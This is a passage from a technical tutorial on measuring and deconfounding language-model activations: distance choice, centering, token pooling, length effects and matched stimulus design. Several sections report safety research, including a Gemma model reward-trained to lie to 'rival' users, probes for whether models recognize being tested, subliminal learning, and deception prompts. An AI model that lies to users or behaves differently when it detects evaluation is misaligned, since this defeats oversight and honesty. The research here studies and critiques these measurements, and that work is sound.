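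Dropping the norm isn't always right, because the norm may be part of the evidence when a claim concerns how strongly a model represents something. The neuroscience study *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* used Euclidean distance because it reflects the overall strength of a brain response as well as its pattern.

A model's behavior does not determine which distance is correct either. If an engineer multiplies the same coordinate of every activation by ten and makes the next step of the computation divide it by ten, the model's outputs stay the same, but the distances and angles between activations change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* proposes weighting each direction in activation space by how much a small step along it changes the predicted probabilities. In 99 tests on 11 models,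 the predicted change closely matched the actual one, with a median ratio of 1.000. Such a distance is less useful for showing that geometry predicts behavior, because its weights already come from the model's outputs.

### Why researchers center activations, and what centering can break

One difficulty with cosine distance is that a language model's activations tend to crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the cosine between randomly paired activations in 21 models and found averages from 0.86 to 0.99. Vectors spread evenly in all directions would average zero. Most of each activation is a component that all items share, and the differences between items are small by comparison.

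The cone forms because the cloud of activations sits far from the origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each token type and follows these averages through the layers. In GPT-2, the norm of the cloud's center grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. A token type's typical distance from the center was about 0.8 times the center's norm in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times in the last layer.

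*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two simple diagnostics for each layer. The first is the average cosine of random pairs. The second divides the norm of the average activation by the average of the norms:

$$\text{mean-norm ratio}=\frac{\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_i h_i\right\|}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\|h_i\|}$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the activation of item *i* and *M* is the number of items. The ratio is near 0 when activations point in all directions and near 1 when a shared direction dominates. In the four-message example it is exactly 1.

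Mean-centering subtracts the average activation from every activation, so that angles reflect differences between items. Schiekiera and colleagues centered their word vectors for this reason. Neuroscientists have long done the same with brain scans, subtracting each small volume of tissue's average response to all conditions (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013, *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*). Centering does not change Euclidean distances, because subtracting the same vector from two activations leaves their difference unchanged.

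But a single average cannot center texts of every length if the activations shift with length. Short texts then lie on one side of the average and long texts on the other, as in the four-message example. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found this in 20,000 Reddit comments. They cut each comment to its first 10 to 150 words and encoded the results with DeBERTa-v3, a model that turns text into vectors. After centering, the average cosine between comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Pairs of very short comments and pairs of long ones looked similar regardless of topic.

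Centering can also reverse a real difference. Liu and Shu reanalyzed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers received an idea from an AI model. The stories of writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike than those of unaided writers, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the encoder. After centering and rescaling every vector to a norm of 1, the AI-assisted stories appeared *less* alike, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. They lay close to the overall average, so subtracting it left only short vectors. Rescaling lengthened these vectors and made a tight cluster look scattered. The squared Euclidean distance from each story to its group's center needs no rescaling, and it recovered the original effect.

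In other cases centering makes almost no difference. Holmström and colleagues measured how often an activation's nearest neighbors come from other languages, and centering changed this measure by only 0.003 on average. A researcher can find out which case applies by computing the distances with and without centering, and explaining any large difference before going further.

Whether geometry predicts behavior can depend on the measure used. Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned the 21 models on English examples and tested them on the same tasks in other languages. They compared performance with four measures of how much a model's activations for different languages overlap. The nearest-neighbor measure correlated with performance at 0.90, but centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities in two sets of activations, correlated at only 0.14.

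Another of the four measures, which correlated at 0.52, first discards all but the directions that account for 98% of the variance. In every model that scored high on this measure, only two directions out of a thousand or more remained. A classifier could not identify a text's language from those two directions, but it was 96 to 99% accurate using the discarded ones. The measure made the languages look mixed together because it had discarded the directions that separated them.

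### The last token or an average over tokens

In most current language models, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation reflects the whole prompt. Averaging the activations over all tokens dilutes information that appears in only a few of them. Another option is to take the largest value in each dimension across the tokens. No option is best in general. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of corporate sustainability text, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the largest values worked best for social and governance content.

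The first token is a particular problem for averages. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied tokens that develop a few enormous values in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models. At least 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary developed them when placed first in the text, regardless of meaning. These values also make the activations of different first tokens point in nearly the same direction. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in the third layer.

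If the first token's vector has a norm of 3,600, it contributes 360 to an average over 10 tokens and 36 to an average over 100. This shared vector therefore has a strong pull on the averages for short prompts and almost none on those for long prompts. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this. Periods and line breaks can have equally large values, so layout can also affect an average.

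Even without these outliers, longer averages lie closer together because differences between words cancel out. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model this by treating each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus random noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* in an average over *n* tokens. For two texts of *m* and *n* tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

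$$\cos(\bar{x},\bar{y})\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c/m}\,\sqrt{1+c/n}},\qquad c=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions and σ² is the variance of the noise in each one. Mitra and Kumar also generated random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, a shared vector of norm 10 and noise of variance 1, which makes *c* about 41. With these values, the formula gives a cosine of 0.20 for two texts of 10 tokens, 0.71 for two of 100 and 0.96 for two of 1,000. None of these texts has any content.

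When *c* is small compared with both lengths, the cosine distance is roughly *c*/2 × (1/*m* + 1/*n*). This affects the choice of length matrix, because the usual matrix of differences in token count has a quite different pattern.

| Lengths of the two texts | Difference in tokens | (1/*m* + 1/*n*)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 0.055 |
| 100 and 100 | 0 | 0.010 |

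A researcher who averages over tokens and uses cosine distance should therefore include a matrix of 1/*m* + 1/*n* among the surface features.

Mitra and Kumar's formula implies that the effect is largest at intermediate values of μ, although they say that it grows with anisotropy. The cosine stays near zero at every length if μ is zero, and near 1 if μ is very large. Even a small change in the cosine can dominate an RSA score, though, because a correlation ignores the scale of the distances.

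The effect is large in some real models. Earlier research found that models trained on code represent programs in other languages as similar to Python. Mitra and Kumar tested this with 164 programming problems, each solved in four languages, and defined "Python proximity" as Python's similarity to the other languages minus their similarity to one another. In four code models, the length ratio of the shortest to the longest solution alone explained 52 to 75% of the variation in Python proximity. When they replaced cosine with CKA in one model, the three surface features they tested explained a combined 13% of the variation instead of 72%, and Python looked like an outlier instead of a hub. However, they could compute CKA only on tokens that occurred in both programs, so this comparison doesn't settle which measure is right.

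Liu and Shu found the same effect in their cut comments, which hold content fixed. Before centering, the average cosine in DeBERTa rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. In BGE, a model trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. In mpnet, another such model, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend. All three models are encoders, not chatbots, but their differences show that researchers cannot assume the effect will be the same size in another model.

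Liu and Shu also offer a simple test that works on any collection of texts. An earlier study by Liu had reported that conservatives' Reddit comments became more alike after 2022, relative to liberals'. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from the whole collection and repeated the analysis. The replacements, which matched the originals only in length, reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the groups. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking.

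Using one token instead of an average does not always remove the influence of length. Mitra and Kumar gave CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 400 captions of different lengths and one fixed image. Length explained 21% of the variation in similarity when they used the final token, and less than 1% when they averaged over tokens.

### The same final token or different ones

Haim and McNamee tested how much it matters whether prompts end in the same token, and whether the answer depends on the distance measure. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 0.3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took 1,000 sequences of 15 tokens and 1,000 of 500 to 600 tokens from a collection of Wikipedia articles. Every sequence ended with a period. They then made a copy of each set with the words of each sequence in random order and the period still at the end.

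In each of the four sets, they read the activations at the final token, which was always a period, and at the fourth token from the end, which varied from sequence to sequence. For every layer, they computed the Euclidean distance and the angle between all pairs of activations, about 500,000 pairs per set. They correlated both measures with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions at the same position.

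| Token | Distance | Correlation with differences in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always a period | Angle | Positive, and rises gradually through the layers |
| Always a period | Euclidean | Positive, and rises gradually through the layers |
| Varies | Angle | Near zero in early layers, clearly positive in late ones |
| Varies | Euclidean | Between negative and zero, and closer to zero in the last layers |

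The third row describes text in its original order. Shuffled text showed no consistent relationship between angle and prediction, so the particular words in the prompt were not enough to produce one. Length cannot explain the late-layer result either, because each analysis compared sequences of nearly equal length. Length could have contributed if Haim and McNamee had pooled the short and long sets. They repeated the analysis with the third token from the end and got the same pattern.

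The identity above explains how the two distances can disagree. Suppose two activations point in the same direction but have norms of 10 and 30, so their Euclidean distance is 20. Two others both have a norm of 10 and are 60 degrees apart, so their Euclidean distance is 10. If predictions depend only on direction, the first pair leads to the same prediction and the second to different ones, even though the first pair is farther apart. When every sequence ends in a period, norms presumably vary less, so the two distances tend to agree.

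Ending every prompt with the same token is a simple way to remove one surface feature, though a period may not be the best choice. If the period has the enormous activation values that Sun and colleagues describe, its middle-layer activations will be almost the same in every prompt, and the differences that matter will be small in comparison.

#### Changing only the direction or only the norm

Haim and McNamee also changed activations directly, using prompts that ask which month comes a given number of months after another. The 144 prompts cover every combination of 12 months and 12 intervals. Llama answered 95% of them correctly, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

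For the first kind of change, they averaged the activations for each starting month and added the difference between two averages to the activation at the month's token, for example to push "January" toward "February". They did the same for the intervals. For the second kind, they grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted and added the difference between two group averages to the activation at the last token. They measured how far each change shifted the model's preference from the old answer to the new one. Changes to the month or interval worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changes to the last token worked in the last third. Angles began to track predictions at about the same depth.

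To separate direction from norm, they repeated the experiment with two variations. In the direction-only version, they replaced an activation's direction with the average direction of the target group and kept its norm. This still changed the answer at the last token in late layers, but did little at the month or interval. In the norm-only version, they kept the direction and rescaled the activation to the target group's average norm, which had almost no effect in any layer. Similar tasks with days of the week and hours on a clock gave the same results.

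The direction-only result is good evidence that the model uses direction in late layers. The norm-only result is weaker than it looks, because the design of these models guarantees part of it. In Llama models, as Sun and colleagues set out, the last step before the output divides the final activation by its norm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Mistral and Qwen models do the same. Doubling the final activation therefore cannot change the prediction at all. In earlier layers the norm can matter somewhat, because later layers add to the activation, and the same addition changes the direction of a larger activation less. Haim and McNamee suggest that the norm makes predictions sharper or flatter without changing their order, but they don't account for the division. The prompts also end in the same word, so the groups' average norms may have been too similar for rescaling to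 change much.

The angle is the better default for late layers and prompts with different final tokens. It is best to choose the distance before computing any scores, since picking the highest-scoring one would favor a positive result.

### Scoring answers with different numbers of tokens

Haim and McNamee compared predictions for a single next token, so answer length could not affect their behavioral score. Many studies need the probability of a whole word or number, which may span several tokens. A model's log probability for a sequence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Each is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to have lower sums. Researchers often divide by the number of tokens to make the comparison fair, but this can create a new association with length.

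Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, encountered this while studying subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers from another model that prefers owls. One proposed explanation is that some number tokens and animal tokens are linked inside the model. Velmurugan tested for such links without any training by telling a model that it loved a certain animal and scoring each number, then telling it that it loved a certain number and scoring the animal. For each of 18 animals, Velmurugan correlated the two scores across 1,110 numbers.

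The numbers were all the strings of one, two or three digits, including those with leading zeros. The two Qwen3 models in the study split every number into single digits, so each number has as many tokens as digits.

| How Velmurugan scored the numbers | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens, all widths | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Average per token, all widths | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| Average per token, standardized within each width | −0.049 | −0.032 |
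| Sum over tokens, three-digit numbers only | −0.050 | −0.048 |

With per-token averages, the numbers and animals appear positively correlated, more strongly in the larger model. Holding width constant removes this correlation and leaves small negative values that are hard to distinguish from zero. For three-digit numbers, the 95% interval includes zero in the smaller model and barely excludes it in the larger one.

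#### How pooling reverses the sign

Let *X* be a number's score, *Y* the animal's score and *w* the width. Each score's distance from its overall average has two parts, the distance from the average for its width and the distance of that average from the overall one:

$$X-\mathbb{E}[X]=\big(X-\mathbb{E}[X\mid w]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid w]-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

The covariance of *X* and *Y* is the average product of their distances from their overall averages. Splitting *Y* in the same way and multiplying gives four products. Two of them combine a distance within a width with a distance between widths. These average to zero, because the distances within each width do. The other two give the law of total covariance:

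$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid w)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid w],\ \mathbb{E}[Y\mid w]\big)$$

The first term is the average covariance among numbers of the same width. The second term depends only on the averages for each width, and it can be larger than the first and have the opposite sign.

Suppose there are only six numbers, three with one token and three with two.

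| Number | Tokens | Sum of log probabilities | Average per token | Animal's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −7 | −7 | −10 |
| 5 | 1 | −6 | −6 | −9 |
| 8 | 1 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| 27 | 2 | −10 | −5 | −8 |
| 41 | 2 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| 96 | 2 | −6 | −3 | −9 |

Within each group, the per-token average and the animal's score have a covariance of −1/3 and a correlation of −0.5. The group averages rise from −6 to −4 for the numbers and from −10 to −8 for the animal as the token count goes from one to two. Each group average is 1 away from the overall average, so the covariance between groups is +1 and the total covariance is −1/3 + 1 = 2/3. Each score has a total variance of 5/3, so the pooled correlation is (2/3)/(5/3), or +0.40.

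Using sums instead of averages reverses the order of the groups. The two-token numbers now have the lower mean score (−8 compared with −6), the covariance between groups becomes −1, and the pooled correlation is −0.71. The correlation within a group is the same either way, because averaging divides every score in the group by the same token count.

In Velmurugan's results, too, the correlations are negative for sums, positive for averages and near zero among numbers with the same number of digits. This is probably because the first digit of a number is hard to predict and later digits are easier, so extra digits lower the sum but raise the average. The 110 numbers with fewer than three digits, out of 1,110 in total, were enough to change the sign.

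The same thing can happen in RSA. If the behavior matrix contains differences in per-token scores, two answers may differ in score only because they have different token counts, and activation distances that depend on token count will correlate with those differences. Researchers can avoid this by scoring a single token or by using answers with the same number of tokens. Otherwise they should compute the correlation separately for each token count before pooling.

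#### Output vectors and activations in Llama

Velmurugan's other experiment avoided the length problem because Llama 3.1 encodes each number of up to three digits as one token. He first compared the 8B and 70B versions using vocabulary geometry, the angles between the fixed vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. The similarity between a number's vector and an animal's vector correlated with the animal's score at 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model.

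He then ran the model on two prompts about different numbers and copied the last token's activation from one run into the other. He used a regression to estimate how closely the final animal scores followed the prompt that supplied the copy, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning completely. For copies made halfway through the layers, the estimate was 0.04 in the 8B model (layer 16 of 32) and 0.77 in the 70B model (layer 40 of 80), so control appeared earlier in the 70B model only relative to its total number of layers. With eight layers left to run, the estimates were 0.59 in the 8B model and 0.95 in the 70B model.

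The two measurements changed in opposite directions, though this is only one pair of models. In the larger model, the fixed vectors predicted behavior less well, while the activation at the last token began to determine the answer at an earlier relative depth.

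## Building stimulus sets in which surface features are matched

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents being tested. Every test prompt in the data is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message. Collecting more prompts of these two kinds won't help, because purpose and layout never vary separately. Statistical adjustment can't help either. Let *x* stand for purpose and *z* for layout, both 1 for the test prompts and 0 for the others, and predict some score *y* from the two:

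$$\hat{y}=a+bx+cz$$

Since *x* equals *z* for every item, the prediction is *a* + (*b* + *c*)*x*, and the data determine only the sum of *b* and *c*. If the sum is 2, then *b* = 2 with *c* = 0, where only purpose matters, fits exactly as well as *b* = 0 with *c* = 2, where only layout matters.

A few exceptions make the problem solvable, but the estimates are much less precise than those from a balanced set. Suppose the set has 1,000 prompts, half of them tests, and 25 prompts in each half have the other half's usual layout. Purpose and layout then correlate at 0.90. The variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.90²), or 5.3, times what it would be if purpose and layout were uncorrelated. The 1,000 prompts therefore give about the same precision as 190 prompts from a balanced set. Researchers should therefore design the set first and use adjustment only for what the design could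 not fix.

### Two labels that agree on every item

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and uses a game to show how it affects a probe. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the opposite one.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
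|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The secret bit and the prescribed answer have identical labels on ally trials, so training a "truth probe" and an "answer probe" on these trials alone produces the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Swapping positives and negatives turns an AUC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so the probe's AUCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 on these trials.

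Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer on rival trials and 0.006 for the truth. The low score for truth does not show that the model had learned to hide it, because a probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the secret bit perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

Testing on held-out items doesn't reveal aliasing that those items share. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on ally trials under different system prompts. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials under one of those prompts, but on the same rival trials, their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

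Fixing this requires changing the items. Adding rival trials separates truth from the prescribed answer. Jayabahu also drew two new letters on every trial to stand for 0 and 1, so that the probe could not succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to write. The correlation between the prescribed answer and the letter's alphabetical order ranged from −0.05 to −0.01.

Separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement to a perfect score, because the probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples (700 instead of roughly 350). The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be decoding a retained copy of it. The probe could decode a stated bit by layer 4, but when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000.

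### Crossing the two factors

A crossed design includes every combination of values of the property of interest and the surface feature. If each has two values, the design has four groups of items, ideally of equal size.

In RSA, each factor becomes a distance matrix of 0s and 1s, like the earlier one for layout. If the set has only two of the four combinations, as in the opening example, the two matrices are identical. With *n* items in each of the four groups, their correlation is

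$$r=-\frac{1}{2(2n-1)}$$

The correlation between the two matrices is −0.50 with one item per group, −0.03 with 10 and −0.003 with 100. Even a perfectly balanced set therefore needs more than a handful of items per group before the matrices are nearly uncorrelated.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design to reexamine evidence that language models recognize when someone is testing them. Earlier studies had trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova assembled prompts with all four combinations of layout and purpose.

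| Layout | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats |

DeepSeek-V3 first sorted the messages by the kind of reasoning they required, then rewrote only those that suited a benchmark template. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the original ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova also matched these two groups on length. The probes took the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as input. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24.

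| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, in the first row, separated its two training groups almost perfectly, and length could hardly have helped it. But it classified 94.5% of the rewritten user messages and none of the MuTual lines as evaluation, because it had learned layout. When only one feature is matched, the others can still differ between the groups, and a classifier will use whichever one separates them.

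Changing the tone of the messages made no such difference. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in formal academic prose without a benchmark layout, the standard probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation.

However, DeepSeek-V3's rewrites sometimes included an answer, which real benchmark questions don't contain. The probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95% afterward. Anyone who uses a model to produce matched items should check a sample for such additions.

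#### What the crossed set still leaves aliased

Training on all four groups reduced the error on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. This shows that the probe no longer relied on layout alone, but it doesn't show that the probe detected evaluation. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so the source of the text is enough to separate deployment from evaluation. A probe that recognized the topics people raise in ShareGPT would produce the same results.

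Another of Devbunova's results fits this explanation. AdvBench and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test model safety, yet both probes classified all 920 prompts from them as deployment. A probe that detected evaluation in general should have classified at least some as evaluation.

The 7.2% also comes from a random 80/20 split of the same four groups. Unless the split kept each ShareGPT message together with its rewritten version, the probe could have been trained on one and tested on the other. Devbunova matched length only between the benchmark questions and the original messages; the MuTual lines are shorter than both, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer.

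Devbunova acknowledges that the study covers one model and that some groups are proxies. The MuTual group is the weakest, because the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test. A stronger design would draw each group from several sources and test the probe on sources left out of its training. None of this affects the main negative result, because the standard probe clearly fails on rewritten messages, whatever the other probe learned. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites that failure as a reason for its own controls on benchmark artifacts.

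### Writing minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen introduced the method in 2018 to evaluate language models systematically, using grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. BLiMP, a later benchmark, has 67,000 such pairs. It could be that large because a program generated the sentences from templates.

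When a template can't express a property, researchers usually have to write the pairs by hand, and those sets tend to be small. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) was built from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one reads like a user asking for help and the other mentions a benchmark or test. This removes the difference in layout that confounded Devbunova's standard probe.

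The two members of each pair still have to differ in some words, and those words are confounded with the property. A probe trained on these 16 pairs could be detecting words such as "benchmark" and "test" rather than the model's recognition of a test. Varying the wording across pairs and evaluating the probe on pairs whose wording never appeared in training both help. With only 16 pairs, a single writing habit can affect most of the set.

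Minimal pairs allow a particularly clean comparison in RSA, because the distance within a pair cannot reflect topic or length if the writer has matched them. Sixteen pairs give 32 items and 496 distances, but only 16 of those distances are within pairs, and most of the others are between prompts about different tasks. Using the 16, a researcher can check whether the pairs furthest apart in activation also differ most in behavior.

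### Keeping only words with the same number of tokens

When items are single words, a researcher can keep only those with a given token count. The matrix of length differences is then all zeros and can't correlate with anything.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether token count explained their results. They placed 800 words from 16 categories in 150 questions and measured how far each word moved the model's answers from the average answer. Specific or rare words, such as the names of famous people, moved the answers more, and their activations varied less from one sentence to another. Rare words tend to split into more tokens, which might produce both results, so Cho and colleagues repeated the analyses using only words with exactly two tokens. This left many words in every category. The patterns persisted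 in all eight models they checked this way.

This rules out token count as the sole explanation, but word frequency still varied. In the full set, the names of famous places appeared 0.22 times per million words on average, while common object nouns appeared 51.36 times, more than 200 times as often.

Restricting items to two tokens also changes which words represent a category. "Great Wall of China" has four words and cannot fit in two tokens, so only famous places with short names remain. Because tokenizers differ, a set matched for one model may not be matched for another. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of whether models follow new definitions of familiar words, uses answers that are a single token under each model's tokenizer where possible. Otherwise, it controls for the difference in token count in the regression. This keeps more items, but the control works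 only if the regression models the effect of token count correctly.

### Sampling within frequency bands

Few words have exactly the same frequency, so researchers sort them into frequency bands. They can then draw the words for all conditions from one band, or run the same experiment in each band and compare the results.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used bands to test whether models copy rare and common words in different ways. The model saw a list of unrelated words, followed by the first five words again, and had to supply the word that came next the first time. The words in each list all came from the same band. Makou and colleagues built the bands in five steps:

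1. They counted every token in the Pile, the text of about 300 billion tokens on which the Pythia models were trained.
2. They kept the 26,863 tokens that were whole words in unaccented Latin letters.
3. They set aside the rarest and the most common 1% and divided the rest into five bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale. The most common word in a band is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest.
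4. They removed capitalized words, because rare words are more often names.
5. For each word length in letters, they kept the same number of words in every band.

Makou and colleagues matched letter count as a precaution. A model that receives a word as a single token does not get its letters as input, but long words may differ from short ones in other ways.

The final two steps removed 89% of the words in the four more frequent bands. Before them, these bands had 25,390 words in total, with between 821 and 14,768 in each. Afterward, they had 703 each. The rarest band had only 97 lowercase words, most of them long. Matching the others to it would have reduced them far below 703, so Makou and colleagues analyzed that band separately, without matching length. In a second task on subject–verb agreement, they could match word length in only three of the five bands.

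For each frequency band, they searched for a circuit, a small set of the network's components and connections that can perform the task almost as well as the whole model. Circuits from different bands had different connections, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences don't establish that the bands rely on separate mechanisms, because circuits found with one band worked about as well on the others, and the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits that did the same job. A matched design can establish that the conditions differ in frequency, but researchers still need repeated measurements to tell whether frequency accounts for a difference in the results.

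#### What else changes when the words become rare

Sampling by frequency is harder with sentences because the words must also make sense together. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerated BLiMP's sentence pairs in three frequency bands, with 67,000 pairs in each. For each of seven models, accuracy differed by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest band, though all seven assigned much lower probabilities to the rarer sentences.

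Besides being lower in frequency, the rare sentences had more unusual word combinations. White and Arase checked the combinations in their sentences against a large collection of American English. In the common band, 17.7% never appeared there, compared with 86.3% in the rarest band.

They also asked three English speakers to pick the correct sentence in 720 pairs. For eight kinds of grammatical contrast on which the models had done worse with rare words, the share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% in the common band to 32.5% in the rarest. One pair in the rarest band contrasts "Splicers weren't readjusted" with "Splicers weren't flounced". The second is wrong because "flounce" doesn't normally take an object, but readers need to know the word to see that.

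On these eight contrasts, the models' accuracy at judging each sentence with a yes or no fell by 6.7 points from the common band to the rarest. When White and Arase removed the questionable items, keeping only pairs for which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence, the fall was 4.2 points, so more than a third of the apparent effect of frequency disappeared.

### Matching existing items by length

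Researchers who can't write new items can select from existing ones. In pairwise matching, they pair items of nearly the same length across the two conditions and discard unpaired items. In histogram matching, they divide the range of lengths into bins and take the same number of items from each condition within each bin.

Nabi (2026) tried both in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, testing whether a single direction in the activations of Qwen3-0.6B separates reasoning problems from factual recall questions. In the first comparison, between MATH-500 math problems and PopQA factual questions, length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairwise matching left only 20 examples, too few to test a probe on 1,024-dimensional activations. Nabi then added problems from GSM8K and questions from TriviaQA, and the pool contained 97,477 items after duplicates were removed. Matching in 10-token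 bins produced a set of 400.

| Classifier, tested on the 400 matched items | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Words only (TF-IDF) | 96.0% | 0.99 |
| One direction in the activations | 99.8% | 1.00 |

Length still predicts the condition because matching equalized only the number of items per bin. In a bin for 20 to 29 tokens, most factual questions might have 21 and most math problems 28. Narrower bins would reduce the imbalance but leave fewer items. Devbunova set the edges of the 30 bins at percentiles of the benchmark lengths, so the bins are narrower at lengths where prompts are more common.

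Vocabulary is the larger problem, because math problems and trivia questions use different words whatever their length. A classifier given only the words tells them apart with 96% accuracy. Nabi treats this as a central limitation and claims only that one direction separates these two groups of tasks, not that the direction represents reasoning.

#### Matched groups can still produce a high RSA score

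Matching two groups on length controls for length in a comparison between the groups, but not in an RSA score over all pairs of items, because lengths still vary within each group.

To see why, suppose the set of cooking and tax messages from the first example now has one message of 10 tokens and one of 80 on each topic, so topic and length are perfectly crossed. As before, length alone determines the activations and the probability of "yes", which is 0.12 at 10 tokens and 0.70 at 80.

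| Pairs | Activation distance | Behavior distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same length (2 pairs) | 0 | 0 |
| Different lengths (4 pairs) | 35 | 0.58 |

The correlation is exactly 1, even though the groups have identical lengths. With this design, the researcher can still see that topic makes no difference, because messages of the same length have the same activation whatever their topic. But to keep length from affecting the overall score, the researcher must give all items the same length, compare only pairs of equal length, or adjust for length statistically.

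### Padding the shorter prompts

Padding adds filler to short prompts until they are as long as the others. It keeps every item in the set, but the filler is also part of the input and can have its own effects.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used padding in a study of deception. The study's measure, residual rank, starts with a matrix that has one row for each token's activation. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on in descending order, give the strength of each direction in the data. Residual rank is the share of the total that lies outside the eight strongest directions:

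$$\text{RR}=1-\frac{\sigma_1+\cdots+\sigma_8}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

Length can affect this measure directly, because a prompt of *L* tokens has at most *L* nonzero singular values. If all *L* were equal, residual rank would be 1 − 8/*L*, which is 0.60 for 20 tokens and 0.80 for 40.

Nyoma tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 20 facts, using honest prompts and prompts that told the model to lie. The lying prompts contained a role-playing instruction and were longer, so Nyoma put repeated copies of "Note:" in front of the honest prompts until the token counts matched.

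| Honest prompts | Residual rank, honest | Residual rank, lie | Ratio | Lie scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.489 | 20 of 20 |
| Padded | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.326 | 20 of 20 |

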